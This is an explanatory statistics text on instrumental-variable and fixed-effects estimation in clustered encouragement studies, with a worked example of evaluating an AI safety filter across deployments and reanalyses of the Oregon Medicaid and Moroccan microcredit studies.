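The average in the first row is zero because two kinds of correlation cancel exactly. Each user's assignment correlates perfectly with itself, but drawing an exact share makes different users' assignments very slightly negatively correlated, since each place that goes to one user is no longer open to the rest.

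With separate coin tosses, φ would be a negligible 1/60,000 in cluster A but one half in a team of two. In half of such teams, the two tosses would match, so either both members would get the prompt or neither would. Those teams provide no comparison. If the developer instead encourages exactly one member of each team, every team provides one. If a single coin toss decides for a whole school, every school has a weight of zero, which produces the 0/0 case from earlier.

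An analyst never has to calculate φ, because the deviations in Z already reflect the outcome of the draw. The formula is useful when planning a study, for working out which clusters will most influence its estimate.

### How pooling reverses the sign

Suppose the developer leaves out the cluster indicators and compares all 44,000 encouraged users with the other 56,000.

| | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference |
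|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 5.90% | 4.86% | +1.05 points |
| Adoption rate | 19.1% | 0% | 19.1 points |

Pooled 2SLS divides 1.05 by 0.191 and gets +5.47 points. The filter reduces harm in all three clusters, yet the pooled estimate suggests an increase larger than the reduction in any one of them.

The mix of users is again the cause. Staff of the company, who rarely meet a harmful output, make up 43% of the users who got no prompt but 14% of those who got one. The filter kept 183 of the users who got a prompt from meeting a harmful output (120 in cluster A, 15 in B and 48 in C). Without it, 2,780 of them (6.32%) would have met one, compared with 4.86% of the users who got no prompt, so the two groups already differed in harm before anyone changed a setting.

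In this example, where nobody adopts the filter without encouragement, the pooled estimate is the sum of two parts. The difference in baseline harm contributes (6.32 − 4.86) / 0.191 = +7.65 points, and the filter's average effect on the 8,400 people who adopted it contributes −2.18 points, for a total of +5.47.

If the filter did nothing at all, pooled 2SLS would therefore report +7.65 points. Zhao and colleagues give the general expression. When every cluster LATE is zero, the top of the pooled ratio, in large samples, is

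sum of (n × e × μ) − ē × sum of (n × μ),

where ē is the encouraged share of all users together. In the example, this is 2,780 − 0.44 × 5,500 = 360 users. The expression is positive when the developer encourages a larger share of users in riskier clusters, and negative when it does the opposite. It is zero if the shares are equal, or if they happen to be unrelated to baseline harm.

An error in the opposite direction would be more dangerous. If the developer had prompted mostly the company's cautious staff and few users of the chat app, a useless filter would have looked protective, and probably no one at the developer would have questioned the result.

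### With half of every cluster encouraged

Now let the developer encourage half of each cluster and change nothing else. The factor e(1 − e) is 0.25 everywhere and cancels, which leaves weights proportional to the number of compliers:

| | Compliers | Weight | Cluster LATE | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.250 | −4 | −1.00 |
| B | 15,000 | 0.625 | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.125 | −2 | −0.25 |
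| All | 24,000 | 1 | | −1.56 |

Pooled 2SLS now gives the same estimate. The harm rate is 5.125% among encouraged users and 5.5% among the rest. Adoption is 24% among encouraged users and zero among the rest, so the estimated effect is −0.375 / 0.24 = −1.56 percentage points. Both figures are the average effect over all 24,000 compliers.

The 2SFE estimate has moved from −1.86 to −1.56, although the filter's effect in every cluster is unchanged. It moved because cluster B's compliers, who gain least, now get more weight. A developer that ran the study with unequal shares and again a year later with equal ones could easily conclude that its filter had become less effective.

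Pooled 2SLS and 2SFE can give different results even when every user has the same chance of encouragement. If a separate coin toss decides whether each user is encouraged, pooled 2SLS weights clusters by their number of compliers in large samples, but 2SFE also multiplies each weight by 1 − φ. The difference is negligible for clusters of thousands of users but substantial for teams of two or three.

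### A simulation in which the treatment does nothing

Zhao and colleagues show that pooling fails on artificial data, where they can set the true effect to zero. They create 100 clusters of 20 people, of whom about 70% are compliers and the rest never-takers. Outcomes vary randomly from person to person with a standard deviation of 1. In half the clusters, they raise everyone's outcome by a fixed amount and also raise the chance of encouragement. They repeat each version of the simulation 1,000 times and average the estimates.

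| Amount by which half the clusters are higher | Chance of encouragement there (50% elsewhere) | Average pooled estimate | Average 2SFE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.175 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.695 | −0.0005 |

Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 roughly quadruples the pooled error, because the error depends on the product of the gap and the difference in encouragement, which also nearly doubles. For these settings, the theorem's formula gives pooled estimates of 0.178 and 0.697, close to the simulation results. Larger samples would only bring the pooled estimates closer to these wrong values.

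The simulation ties encouragement to risk by design, so we can't use it to estimate how often real studies go wrong in this way. But a real developer might well do the same for good reasons, by promoting a safety feature hardest where it sees the most harm.

### Matching the indicators to the lottery

Each group whose members all had the same chance of being prompted in the lottery needs its own indicator. Often these groups are the deployments. But if the developer prompts 20% of the company's staff in March and 50% of those who join in April, the two groups need separate indicators.

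The original analysis of the Oregon health insurance lottery therefore included an indicator for each combination of household size and survey wave. With the same indicators and data on 23,441 people, Słoczyński and colleagues estimate that Medicaid coverage led compliers to make about one more outpatient visit over six months.

It is tempting to save effort by including one set of indicators for household size and another for wave. This can go badly wrong. Suppose two apps each operate in two countries, with 10,000 users in each combination, and the filter does nothing:

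| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| First app | 8% harmed, 80% encouraged | 2% harmed, 20% encouraged |
| Second app | 2% harmed, 20% encouraged | 8% harmed, 80% encouraged |

The overall harm rate is 5% in each app and each country, and half of the users in each receive the prompt. Separate indicators for app and country therefore have no differences to absorb. If the prompt raises adoption from zero to 10%, the regression with these indicators estimates that the useless filter raises the harm rate among compliers by 36 percentage points, the same as with no indicators. With one indicator for each of the four app-country combinations, the estimate is zero.

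Econometricians call a regression "saturated" if it has an indicator for every combination of covariate values. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of Angrist and Imbens's work, explains that without saturation or some further assumption, the estimate mixes the compliers' effects with those of always-takers and never-takers, and gives some of the always-takers' and never-takers' effects negative weight. One sufficient assumption is that the chance of encouragement is a simple sum, such as 20% plus 10 percentage points for one app plus 5 points for one country. An equal chance for every deployment is also sufficient.

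Whether separate sets of indicators are enough depends on how the lottery worked. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates a machine-learning system that recommends how to allocate medicines. It uses a government's random assignment of the system as the instrument for how far the recommendations were followed. The regression has indicators for district, quarter and type of health facility. If every facility had the same chance of assignment, three separate sets are enough. If the chance varied between combinations of district, quarter and facility type, the regression would need an indicator for each combination.

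### What the theorem assumes

Adding cluster indicators does not correct for an invalid instrument. If the message has a direct effect of −0.1 points in every cluster, the 2SFE estimate is off by −0.1 / 0.205 = −0.49 points. If defiers outnumber compliers in a cluster, that cluster's first stage and weight are both negative. The weighted average can then fall outside the range of the cluster effects.

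The theorem also assumes that clusters are independent of one another and that no single cluster contains more than a negligible share of all users. It allows users within a cluster to affect one another's records in complicated ways, because the resulting errors average out over many clusters. These assumptions suit a study of several hundred schools but not the three deployments here, since cluster A alone has 60% of the users.

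If there are only a few large clusters, the developer can use *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Imperfect Compliance*, which derives the same weights for a fixed number of groups that each keep growing. The factor 1 − φ disappears because the share of users who are encouraged converges to its target as a group grows. But the result assumes that users are independent draws from one population. Ordinary users of a chat app may roughly satisfy this assumption, but the coding assistant's users work together and probably copy one another's prompts.

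Both results describe the value that the estimate approaches with enough data. It takes a separate calculation to find how far the estimate may be from that value in a study of a given size.

Even an accurate weighted average can hide what the developer most needs to know. Suppose the filter raises harm among compliers in the coding assistant by 2.9 points, perhaps because staff turn to workarounds, while its effects in the other two clusters stay the same. The 2SFE estimate is then exactly zero, even though, among the encouraged users, the filter has spared 120 people in the chat app and 48 in the tutoring service from a harmful output and caused 87 more of the company's staff to encounter one.

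## Choosing which average of the cluster effects to report

In the three-deployment example, the filter cuts harm among compliers by 4 points in the chat app (cluster A), 0.5 points in the coding assistant (B) and 2 points in the tutoring service (C). The developer can report an overall effect of −1.00, −1.56, −1.86 or −2.75 points, depending only on how much weight it gives each cluster. All four figures are correctly calculated from the same users and the same lottery.

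A developer that chooses an average after seeing the results will tend to favour the one that makes the safety feature look best, so it should name the average in its pre-launch plan.

### Three regressions and their weights

Słoczyński and colleagues compare three regressions that each estimate a different weighted average of the cluster LATEs. As before, n is the number of users in a cluster, e is the encouraged share, and π is the first stage.

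| Estimate | Weight before scaling | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2SFE) | n × e(1 − e) × π | 34.2% | 54.8% | 11.0% | −1.86 |
| Interacted | n × e(1 − e) × π² | 10.0% | 80.3% | 9.6% | −1.00 |
| All-complier | n × π | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | −1.56 |

The standard estimate is the 2SFE estimate already described. The interacted estimate goes back to a 1995 paper by Angrist and Imbens. Its first regression multiplies encouragement by each cluster indicator, so encouragement can raise adoption by 10 points in cluster A, 50 in B and 30 in C. Its second regression is the same as in 2SFE, with one coefficient for adoption and an indicator for each cluster. But predicted adoption now moves five times as far in cluster B as in cluster A, and a regression gives more weight to groups in which the explanatory variable moves further.

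The 2SFE calculation gave cluster sums of −60, −12 and −9.6 for harm and 1,500, 2,400 and 480 for adoption. The interacted version multiplies each sum by its cluster's first stage before adding them up, which gives −14.88 / 1,494 = −0.00996, or −1.00 points. The first stage already affected the weights once, through the number of compliers, so multiplying by it again makes the weights depend on the square of the first stage.

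The all-complier average counts every complier equally. It is the LATE for the three deployments taken together.

### Why one added set of terms is enough

To estimate the all-complier average, the developer adds one set of terms to the standard regression. Each term is encouragement multiplied by a cluster indicator from which the developer has subtracted that cluster's share of all users. With cluster A as the baseline, the added terms in the example are

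Z × (B − 0.3) and Z × (C − 0.1),

where B is 1 for the company's staff and 0 for everyone else, and C is the same for the tutoring service's pupils. Encouragement, Z, remains the only instrument, and adoption remains the only variable that needs one.

The regression needs only one set of interactions to let both encouragement's effect on adoption and the filter's effect differ across clusters. This is enough because, with one treatment and one instrument, two-stage least squares divides the coefficient on Z when the outcome is harm by the coefficient on Z when the outcome is adoption, and both regressions include the interactions.

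Subtracting the shares turns each coefficient on Z into an average over all users. The ITTs in the three clusters are −0.40, −0.25 and −0.60 points, and their average, weighted by users, is −0.375. The first stages average 24 points, so the estimate is −0.375 / 0.24 = −1.56 points. Without the subtraction, the coefficients on Z would describe only cluster A, and the estimate would be −4 points.

The developer can therefore get the all-complier average without this regression by averaging the ITTs over users, averaging the first stages over users, and then dividing the first average by the second.

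Zhao, Ding and Li (2025), in *Two-stage least squares with treatment-covariate interactions for treatment effect heterogeneity*, reach the same average by multiplying *adoption` by the cluster indicators. Their version needs an instrument for each product, and the analyst must subtract from each indicator that cluster's share of the compliers instead of its share of the users. In the example, subtracting complier shares (0.625 for B and 0.125 for C) gives −1.56, while subtracting user shares gives −2.75.

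### Weighting by users

That −2.75 is the average of the cluster LATEs weighted by the number of users: 0.6 × −4 + 0.3 × −0.5 + 0.1 × −2. The chat app gets the largest weight because it has 60% of the users, but only 6,000 of its 60,000 users are compliers, compared with 15,000 of the company's 30,000 staff. This average therefore gives each complier in the chat app five times the weight of each complier at the company.

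The effect on all users is −2.75 only if the filter would, on average, help each cluster's always-takers and never-takers as much as its compliers. The lottery doesn't provide any evidence for this.

### How much the choice matters in real data

Słoczyński and colleagues apply all three regressions to the Oregon health insurance lottery. In the full sample, the standard and all-complier estimates are both 1.001 extra outpatient visits in six months, and the interacted estimate is 1.010. The effect of insurance varies a lot between the groups defined by household size and survey wave, but it has little relation to the weights, so the choice of average hardly changes the estimate.

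They then take only the 58 people in three-person households, and the estimates separate:

| Survey wave | People | Extra visits | All-complier weight | Standard weight | Interacted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.1 | 35% | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 26 | 6 | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 18 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Estimate | 58 | | 4.02 | 2.79 | 2.27 |

The first wave had the strongest first stage and the most even split between winners and losers, so the standard and interacted regressions give it most of the weight. Insurance also had its smallest effect in that wave.

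This example illustrates the arithmetic well but tells us very little about Medicaid. The variances in the paper imply that only six of the 58 people had lost the lottery, including one in the second wave. The "6 extra visits" for that wave therefore comes from comparing 25 winners with one loser. The reported standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays by chance, are between 1.1 and 1.3 visits. These are probably too small, because a single loser can't show how much losers differ from one another.

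Simulated data give a cleaner test because the researcher knows the true effect. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, half of the people belong to a group where the chance of encouragement is 50%, 70% are compliers and the treatment lowers the outcome by 1. The other half belong to a group where the chance is 90%, only 20% are compliers and the treatment raises the outcome by 4. The true average effect over all compliers is +1/9. Across 1,000 simulated studies of 10,000 people each, almost all of the standard and interacted estimates were below −0.4. Based on the weights in the first table, the expected averages are −0.53 for the standard estimate and −0.86 for the interacted one. If the outcome were harm, a filter that slightly increased it on average among compliers would have looked protective almost every time, even though the lottery was valid and there were no defiers.

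### The case for precision

Słoczyński and colleagues recommend the all-complier average, at least as a check on whatever else a study reports. The standard and interacted estimates also describe groups of compliers, but who is in those groups depends on things like how the survey was scheduled, and the researchers call them "of no substantive interest".

A developer might prefer the other weights because they can give a more precise estimate. If the filter has the same effect in every cluster, all of these averages have the same true value, so the developer may as well estimate whichever one has the least sampling error. If outcomes are equally variable in every cluster, the variance of a cluster's estimate is roughly proportional to 1 / (n × e(1 − e) × π²). The most precise average weights each cluster in proportion to the inverse of that variance, which gives the interacted weights.

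Under those conditions, the standard error in the three-deployment example would be larger than the interacted estimate's by 13% for the all-complier average and 29% for the standard estimate, so precision is no reason to prefer the standard estimate here. The standard estimate gives more weight than the all-complier average does to the chat app, where few people respond to the prompt. It does better when first stages are similar and encouraged shares differ.

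Precision is also a good reason to prefer the interacted estimate only if the developer knows in advance that the cluster effects are similar. In the example they differ by a factor of eight, and the interacted estimate would be a precise measure of the effect for mostly one company's staff.

Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, note that some statisticians treat averages with unequal weights as worthwhile targets in their own right. This can make sense in medicine, where an even split of patients between two treatments may mean that their doctors are undecided. In an encouragement study, an even split usually means only that a customer agreed to a 50% share.

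The all-complier average is the better main result to report. A developer that encourages the same share of every cluster gets it from the standard regression, and adding interactions to the first stage as a precaution would move the estimate away from it. In the example, with half of every cluster encouraged, the standard estimate is −1.56 and the interacted estimate is −0.88.

### How many compliers an estimate represents

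Poirier and Słoczyński propose measuring how far an estimate departs from the all-complier average by finding the largest group of compliers whose average effect equals the estimate whatever the cluster effects are. Dividing each cluster's weight by its share of the compliers and inverting the largest of these ratios gives the group's size as a fraction of all compliers.

For the standard estimate in the example, the largest ratio is cluster A's, at 34.2 / 25 = 1.37, and 1 / 1.37 = 0.73. The group consists of all the compliers in cluster A and a random 64% of those in the other two clusters. Applying the same rule to the other averages gives:

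| Estimate | From A's 6,000 compliers | From B's 15,000 | From C's 3,000 | Share of all compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-complier | 6,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Interacted | 1,875 | 15,000 | 1,800 | 78% |
| Standard | 6,000 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 73% |
| Weighted by users | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 42% |

The interacted estimate scores higher than the standard one but is further from the all-complier average (0.57 points away, compared with 0.30). The measure uses no data on harm, so it doesn't reflect that the interacted estimate drops mostly the chat app's compliers, whom the filter helps most. A low score is a warning that an estimate *could* be far from the all-complier average.

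Leaving out the outcome is practical because one calculation then covers every outcome in a study. In Oregon, where the public data include 30 outcomes, Poirier and Słoczyński find that the standard estimate represents 94% of compliers and the interacted estimate represents 75%. About 29% of the people surveyed were compliers, so these figures correspond to 27% and 22% of the whole sample. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the published weights imply that the two estimates represent about 59% and 49% of compliers.

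An outsider who knows only the headline figure and its score can also bound the all-complier average. Suppose a developer publishes −1.86 with a score of 73%, and a regulator assumes that the filter's effect among compliers lies between −5 and 0 in every cluster. Then 73% of compliers have an average effect of −1.86 and the other 27% have an average effect between −5 and 0, so the all-complier average lies between −2.71 and −1.36. The developer doesn't need this range because it can calculate the all-complier average, −1.56, directly from its cluster data.

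### When some clusters contain defiers

All of this assumes there are no defiers. If the encouragement discourages people from using the feature in some clusters, the all-complier regression can give badly wrong estimates, and the interacted regression becomes more attractive.

Słoczyński and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, where half of each group receives encouragement. In one group, 20% of people are compliers and none are defiers, and the treatment raises compliers' outcomes by 1. In the other, 10% are defiers and none are compliers, and the treatment raises defiers' outcomes by 4. The average effect on everyone who responds to the encouragement is (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.3 = 2.

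Encouragement raises the average outcome by 0.2 in the group with compliers. In the group with defiers, it stops people from taking a treatment that would have raised their outcomes, so it lowers the average by 0.4. The first stages are +0.2 and −0.1. Both the standard and the all-complier regressions therefore give

(0.2 − 0.4) / (0.2 − 0.1) = −2.

The estimate is negative even though the treatment raises the outcome of everyone who responds. For a safety filter the signs would be reversed, so a filter that reduced harm in both groups would appear to increase it.

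The interacted regression squares the first stages, which makes both weights positive:

(0.2² × 1 + 0.1² × 4) / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6.

This has the right sign and is between the two effects, though it isn't quite 2. It works only because neither group contains both compliers and defiers. If a group did, its own ratio of ITT to first stage could be misleading, and no choice of weights would fix that.

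Another remedy, mentioned in *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (Słoczyński, 2020), is to swap the labels "encouraged" and "not encouraged" in every group with a negative first stage and then run the standard regression. In the two-group example, this gives exactly 2. In practice, the analyst has to estimate which groups to swap from the same data, and Słoczyński leaves the consequences of that to future work.

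### Many small clusters

The interacted regression can estimate every first stage well with three deployments of at least 10,000 users each, but not with several hundred school classes, where poorly estimated first stages introduce a bias.

Suppose the prompt has no effect on adoption in two classes of 20 pupils, each with ten encouraged pupils. By chance, two more encouraged than unencouraged pupils adopt the filter in one class, and two fewer in the other. The estimated first stages are +20 and −20 points. These errors cancel in the standard regression, but the interacted regression squares them, so both classes get a positive weight although neither contains any information about the filter's effect. The result in such classes depends on which pupils happened to want the filter, so self-selection biases the estimate again. Econometricians call this many-instrument bias, because each cluster's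 interaction with encouragement acts as a separate instrument.

The usual remedy is a jackknife, which predicts each user's adoption from a first stage that leaves that user out, so the user's own choice can't influence the prediction. Słoczyński and colleagues recommend two versions for this setting, UJIVE and FEJIV. They also recommend a test by Mikusheva and Sun of whether the instruments are jointly strong enough for a jackknife to work. If the test statistic is below 4.14, there may be no reliable estimator of this average.

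The correction can be large. Słoczyński and colleagues use data on 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia to estimate how detention before trial affects sentence length. The instrument is whether the most lenient bail judge heard the case. Formal tests reject the assumption that this judge made detention less likely in every group of defendants. The estimated effect of detention is an additional 666 days with the standard regression and 130 with the interacted regression. After a jackknife correction, it is between 51 and 56 days and no longer distinguishable from zero.

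### Which average answers which question

A developer may need more than one of these figures and should print the corresponding question next to each. The table also includes averages that don't come from any of the three regressions.

| Question | What to report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the filter help the people whom a prompt can persuade? | All-complier average | −1.56 |
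| How much did it help the people who adopted it during this study? | Cluster LATEs weighted by adopters, if there are no always-takers | −2.18 |
| How much would harm fall if every user got the prompt instead of nobody? | Cluster ITTs weighted by users | −0.375 |
| How much would harm fall if every user had the filter, supposing that compliers are typical of their cluster? | Cluster LATEs weighted by users | −2.75 |
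| Does the filter work at all, supposing that its effect is the same everywhere? | Interacted estimate, with a jackknife if clusters are small and numerous | −1.00 |
| Does it work if the prompt may put people off in some clusters? | Interacted estimate, if no cluster has both compliers and defiers | −1.00 |
| What would an ordinary regression with cluster indicators find? | Standard estimate | −1.86 |
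| Which deployments benefit most? | Each cluster's LATE separately | −4, −0.5 and −2 |

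## Standard errors, weak instruments and sample size

Every count in the three-deployment example equals its expected value. A real lottery would put slightly more of the riskier users in one half than in the other, so the estimate would differ from the true value. To allow for this, the developer can report a 95% confidence interval, which in a large study is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

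### What changes from one repeat to the next

A standard error measures how much estimates would vary if the study were repeated, so its size depends on what would change between repeats. If the developer wants to know what the filter does in its own three deployments, only the lottery would change. If it wants to predict what the filter will do for next year's customers, the repeats would include other deployments, where the filter may work better or worse.

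Standard errors also depend on the unit of randomisation. In the Oregon lottery, a winner's whole household could apply for Medicaid, so Słoczyński and colleagues treat households as the independent units. They estimate one extra visit, with a standard error of 0.13. A developer that draws lots among whole schools likewise has only as many independent draws as there are schools. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, discuss an old approximation that multiplies the variance in this case by 1 + ρm, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the correlation between schoolmates' outcomes. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is six times as large.

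### Two standard errors for 2SFE

Let r be the part of a user's outcome that the 2SFE regression leaves unexplained:

r = (Y − Ȳ) − estimate × (D − D̄),

where Ȳ and D̄ are the averages in the user's cluster. For each cluster, let S be the sum of (Z − Z̄) × r over its users. Then

cluster-robust standard error = √(sum of S² over clusters) / sum of (Z − Z̄) × D over users.

The user-level standard error has the same denominator, but squares each user's (Z − Z̄) × r separately before adding them up. In the three-deployment example, a cluster's S is its sum for harm minus the estimate (−0.0186) times its sum for adoption:

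| | Sum for harm | Sum for adoption | S | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | 1,500 | −32.1 | 1,028 |
| B | −12 | 2,400 | 32.7 | 1,070 |
| C | −9.6 | 480 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| All | −81.6 | 4,380 | 0 | 2,098 |

The cluster-robust standard error is √2,098 / 4,380 = 0.0105, or 1.05 points, which gives an interval from −3.9 to +0.2. The user-level standard error is 0.78 points, which gives an interval from −3.4 to −0.3. The filter's effect is therefore statistically significant only with the user-level standard error.

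These data contain no chance error, so S differs from zero only because the filter helps cluster A's compliers more than average and cluster B's less. The 1.05 measures only how much the three effects differ.

### Whether to cluster

Zhao and colleagues use the cluster-robust formula for 2SFE, and stress that it is still needed when the regression includes cluster indicators. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that an indicator removes a shock only if the shock affects everyone in the cluster equally. A good teacher, for example, may help some pupils more than others. At a company, a prompt that gets past the safeguards might circulate among the engineers and never reach the accountants. The engineers' outcomes would then still be correlated after the regression had removed the company average.

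That correlation makes the estimate much less precise if the developer randomized encouragement by team, because all the engineers might be in the same group. If it randomized individual users instead, the prompt would reach both encouraged and unencouraged engineers, and much of its effect would cancel out.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue roughly this in the final version of their paper. They treat the people and their potential outcomes as fixed, so chance enters only through sampling and treatment assignment. They see no reason to cluster standard errors when units are sampled at random and randomised individually, even if outcomes within a cluster are strongly correlated. MacKinnon and colleagues instead treat the whole data set as one draw from a random process that could have produced other shocks.

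In a simulation in the 2017 draft, a treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of 100 clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. Over 10,000 random samples of about 100,000 people, the regression with cluster indicators had an average user-level standard error of 0.007, and its intervals contained zero 95% of the time, as they should. The average clustered standard error was 0.131, almost 19 times as large, but it would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been randomly drawn from 1,000. The data look the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which clusters it wants to draw conclusions about.

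For cases in between, Abadie and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two variances. If every cluster has the same encouraged share and the study includes a fraction q of the clusters of interest, the clustered variance gets a weight of 1 − q. A developer that studies 40 of its 100 schools would give it a weight of 60%. They derive this formula for ordinary regressions with many large clusters, so it applies directly to the ITT and only by analogy to the LATE.

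Their simulations give another reason to encourage the same share everywhere. When every cluster had the same chance of treatment, 95.5% of the user-level intervals from the regression with indicators contained the true average effect. When the chance varied widely between clusters, only 28% did, because the estimate depended heavily on which clusters happened to get an even split.

### Twelve customers, one of them enormous

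The large-sample theory behind the cluster-robust formula assumes many clusters, none of them dominant. Zhao and colleagues require the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of users, to approach zero as the study grows. For 500 classes of 20 pupils, this ratio is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. For 12 company customers with 12,000 users in total, 6,000 of them from one customer, it is 3,000.

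One large customer can make the 2SFE estimate look statistically significant even when the filter's average effect over all possible customers is zero. Suppose the effect varies between customers, and the largest customer has half the weight and an effect of x, while the small customers' effects roughly cancel out. The estimate is then about x/2. The largest customer's own effect differs from the estimate by about x/2, and multiplying this difference by the customer's weight of one half gives a standard error of about x/4. The estimate is therefore about two standard errors from zero whatever x is, and the threshold for significance is 1.96.

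MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simulation with this problem. With half the sample in one of 201 clusters, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time, and adding more small clusters made it worse. Studies of American corporate law have the same problem, because about half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware. With 12 customers, the small ones contribute more to the standard error, but it is still only about 60% of its proper size.

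*Cross Sectional Regression with Cluster Dependence* (Dey, Basak and Das, 2024) reports similarly uneven cluster sizes in an Indian industrial survey. In the state of Tripura, one industry had 323 units and the other 49 industries averaged six each. The paper proposes reducing each cluster to its averages, so that every cluster counts once. This would be useless in a well-designed encouragement study, because if the developer encourages half of every cluster, all the clusters have the same average Z and there is no variation in encouragement between them from which to estimate an effect.

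Even when clusters are similar in size, a single one can strongly influence the estimate. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) re-examines an experiment on competition between shops in 72 markets of similar size. The estimated effect on log prices was −0.0147, but dropping one market at a time gave estimates from −0.0176 to −0.0107. The developer should also drop each of its own clusters in turn. In the three-deployment example, the estimate is −0.75 points without cluster A and −3.52 without cluster B.

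### What to do with few clusters

If the developer only wants to know about its 12 current customers, it can treat each one as a large stratum with its own lottery. It calculates a user-level standard error for each customer's LATE, multiplies it by that customer's weight, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. In the three-deployment example, the clusters' standard errors are 2.19, 0.26 and 1.61 points, which gives

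√((0.342 × 2.19)² + (0.548 × 0.26)² + (0.110 × 1.61)²) = 0.78,

the user-level figure from before. A dominant customer causes no trouble here, because its own users provide the evidence about chance error. *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Imperfect Compliance* supplies the theory for this case.

Another option is the wild bootstrap, which replaces the large-sample formula with a simulation:

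1. Pick an effect to test, such as zero, and work out each user's unexplained outcome and adoption if it were true.
2. Toss one coin per cluster. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all the unexplained parts in that cluster.
3. Rebuild the data from the new signs and estimate the effect again.
4. Repeat for every pattern of signs, or a large random selection, and see how extreme the real estimate is by comparison.

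*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) shows that with a few large clusters, which can differ in size, the false-positive rate is approximately right as long as encouragement clearly changes adoption in at least one of them. To have any power at the 5% level, the test needs at least six clusters with a strong first stage. With twelve customers as clusters, there are 4,096 patterns of signs, which is plenty. With only three, there are eight patterns, and because reversing every sign produces a mirror image, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/4. The theory also assumes that the effect is the same in every cluster.

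Randomisation inference relies only on the lottery. To test the hypothesis that the filter lowers every user's chance of harm by 2 percentage points, the developer adds 0.02 to each adopter's outcome. If the hypothesis is true, encouragement makes no difference to these adjusted outcomes. The developer reruns the lottery on a computer 10,000 times under the original rules, calculates the difference in adjusted outcomes between the two halves each time, and rejects the hypothesis if the real difference is more extreme than 95% of the simulated ones. The test is valid with any number of clusters, even if outcomes are correlated. Its weakness is that the hypothesis assumes the same effect for everyone.

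None of these methods lets the developer generalise from one giant customer to other giant customers. It should report that customer's result separately.

### When cluster indicators cost precision

Pooled 2SLS and 2SFE can both be valid when clusters are alike, and then precision is a reason to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the case where every complier has the same effect:

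variance of pooled 2SLS / variance of 2SFE = κ × (1 + c × σα² / σε²).

Here σα² is the variance of outcomes between clusters and σε² is the variance between users in the same cluster. κ is the share of the variation in encouragement that lies within clusters. The symbol c measures how much the overall encouraged share varies by chance, and equals 1 when each user gets a separate coin toss.

If a separate coin toss decides whether each user is encouraged, and every cluster has m users, κ is 1 − 1/m. 2SFE is then more precise only if σα²/σε² exceeds 1/(m − 1). For teams of two, this means outcomes would have to vary more between teams than within them. If the developer encourages exactly the same share of each cluster, κ is 1 and c is 0, so the two estimators have equal variance.

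Cluster indicators do little for precision when the outcome is a rare harm. If 5% of users encounter a harmful output on average, and clusters' rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, σα²/σε² is less than 0.01. When encouragement is assigned by coin toss, 2SFE is then more precise than pooled 2SLS only in clusters of more than about 120 users. In classes of 20, its standard error is about 2% larger, which is worth accepting to avoid an estimate with the wrong sign.

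Zhao and colleagues check the theory on simulated data with 200 clusters averaging ten people. Half the people are compliers, the chance of encouragement varies between 40% and 60%, and the true effect is 1. The table gives the average length of the 95% interval over 1,000 runs, with and without adjustment for background variables.

| Differences between clusters | Pooled 2SLS | 2SFE | Pooled, adjusted | 2SFE, adjusted |
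|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Moderate | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Small | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

All the methods' intervals contained the true effect between 94% and 96% of the time. (The paper gives σα²/σε² as 0.5, 0.125 and 0.02 for the three rows. Its outcome formula counts one cluster variable twice, though, which makes the ratios about 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and the interval lengths fit those.)

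Adjusted pooled 2SLS does well because it can adjust for cluster-level covariates, such as last year's harm rate. 2SFE can't adjust for these covariates because its cluster indicators already absorb them.

### Microcredit in Morocco

Zhao and colleagues also reanalyse a real encouragement study, in which a lender began promoting small loans in rural Morocco in 2006. The original researchers matched 162 villages into 81 pairs and randomly chose one village in each pair for the promotion. The reanalysis covers 4,934 households that a statistical model had picked out as likely borrowers, of which 2,448 lived in villages with the promotion. Across both groups of villages, 410 households (8.3%) took a loan. The first stage is therefore at most 410 / 2,448, or about 17 percentage points, and is lower if anyone borrowed in the villages without the promotion.

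The outcome is the value, in Moroccan dirhams, of what a household produced from farming, livestock and other business. The cluster indicators are for pairs of villages, since each village is entirely in one group or the other.

| Estimator | Effect of a loan | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled 2SLS | 36,807 | 18,883 | −202 to 73,816 |
| Pooled 2SLS, adjusted | 36,689 | 17,602 | 2,190 to 71,188 |
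| 2SFE | 37,343 | 18,745 | 603 to 74,083 |
| 2SFE, adjusted | 36,253 | 17,509 | 1,936 to 70,569 |

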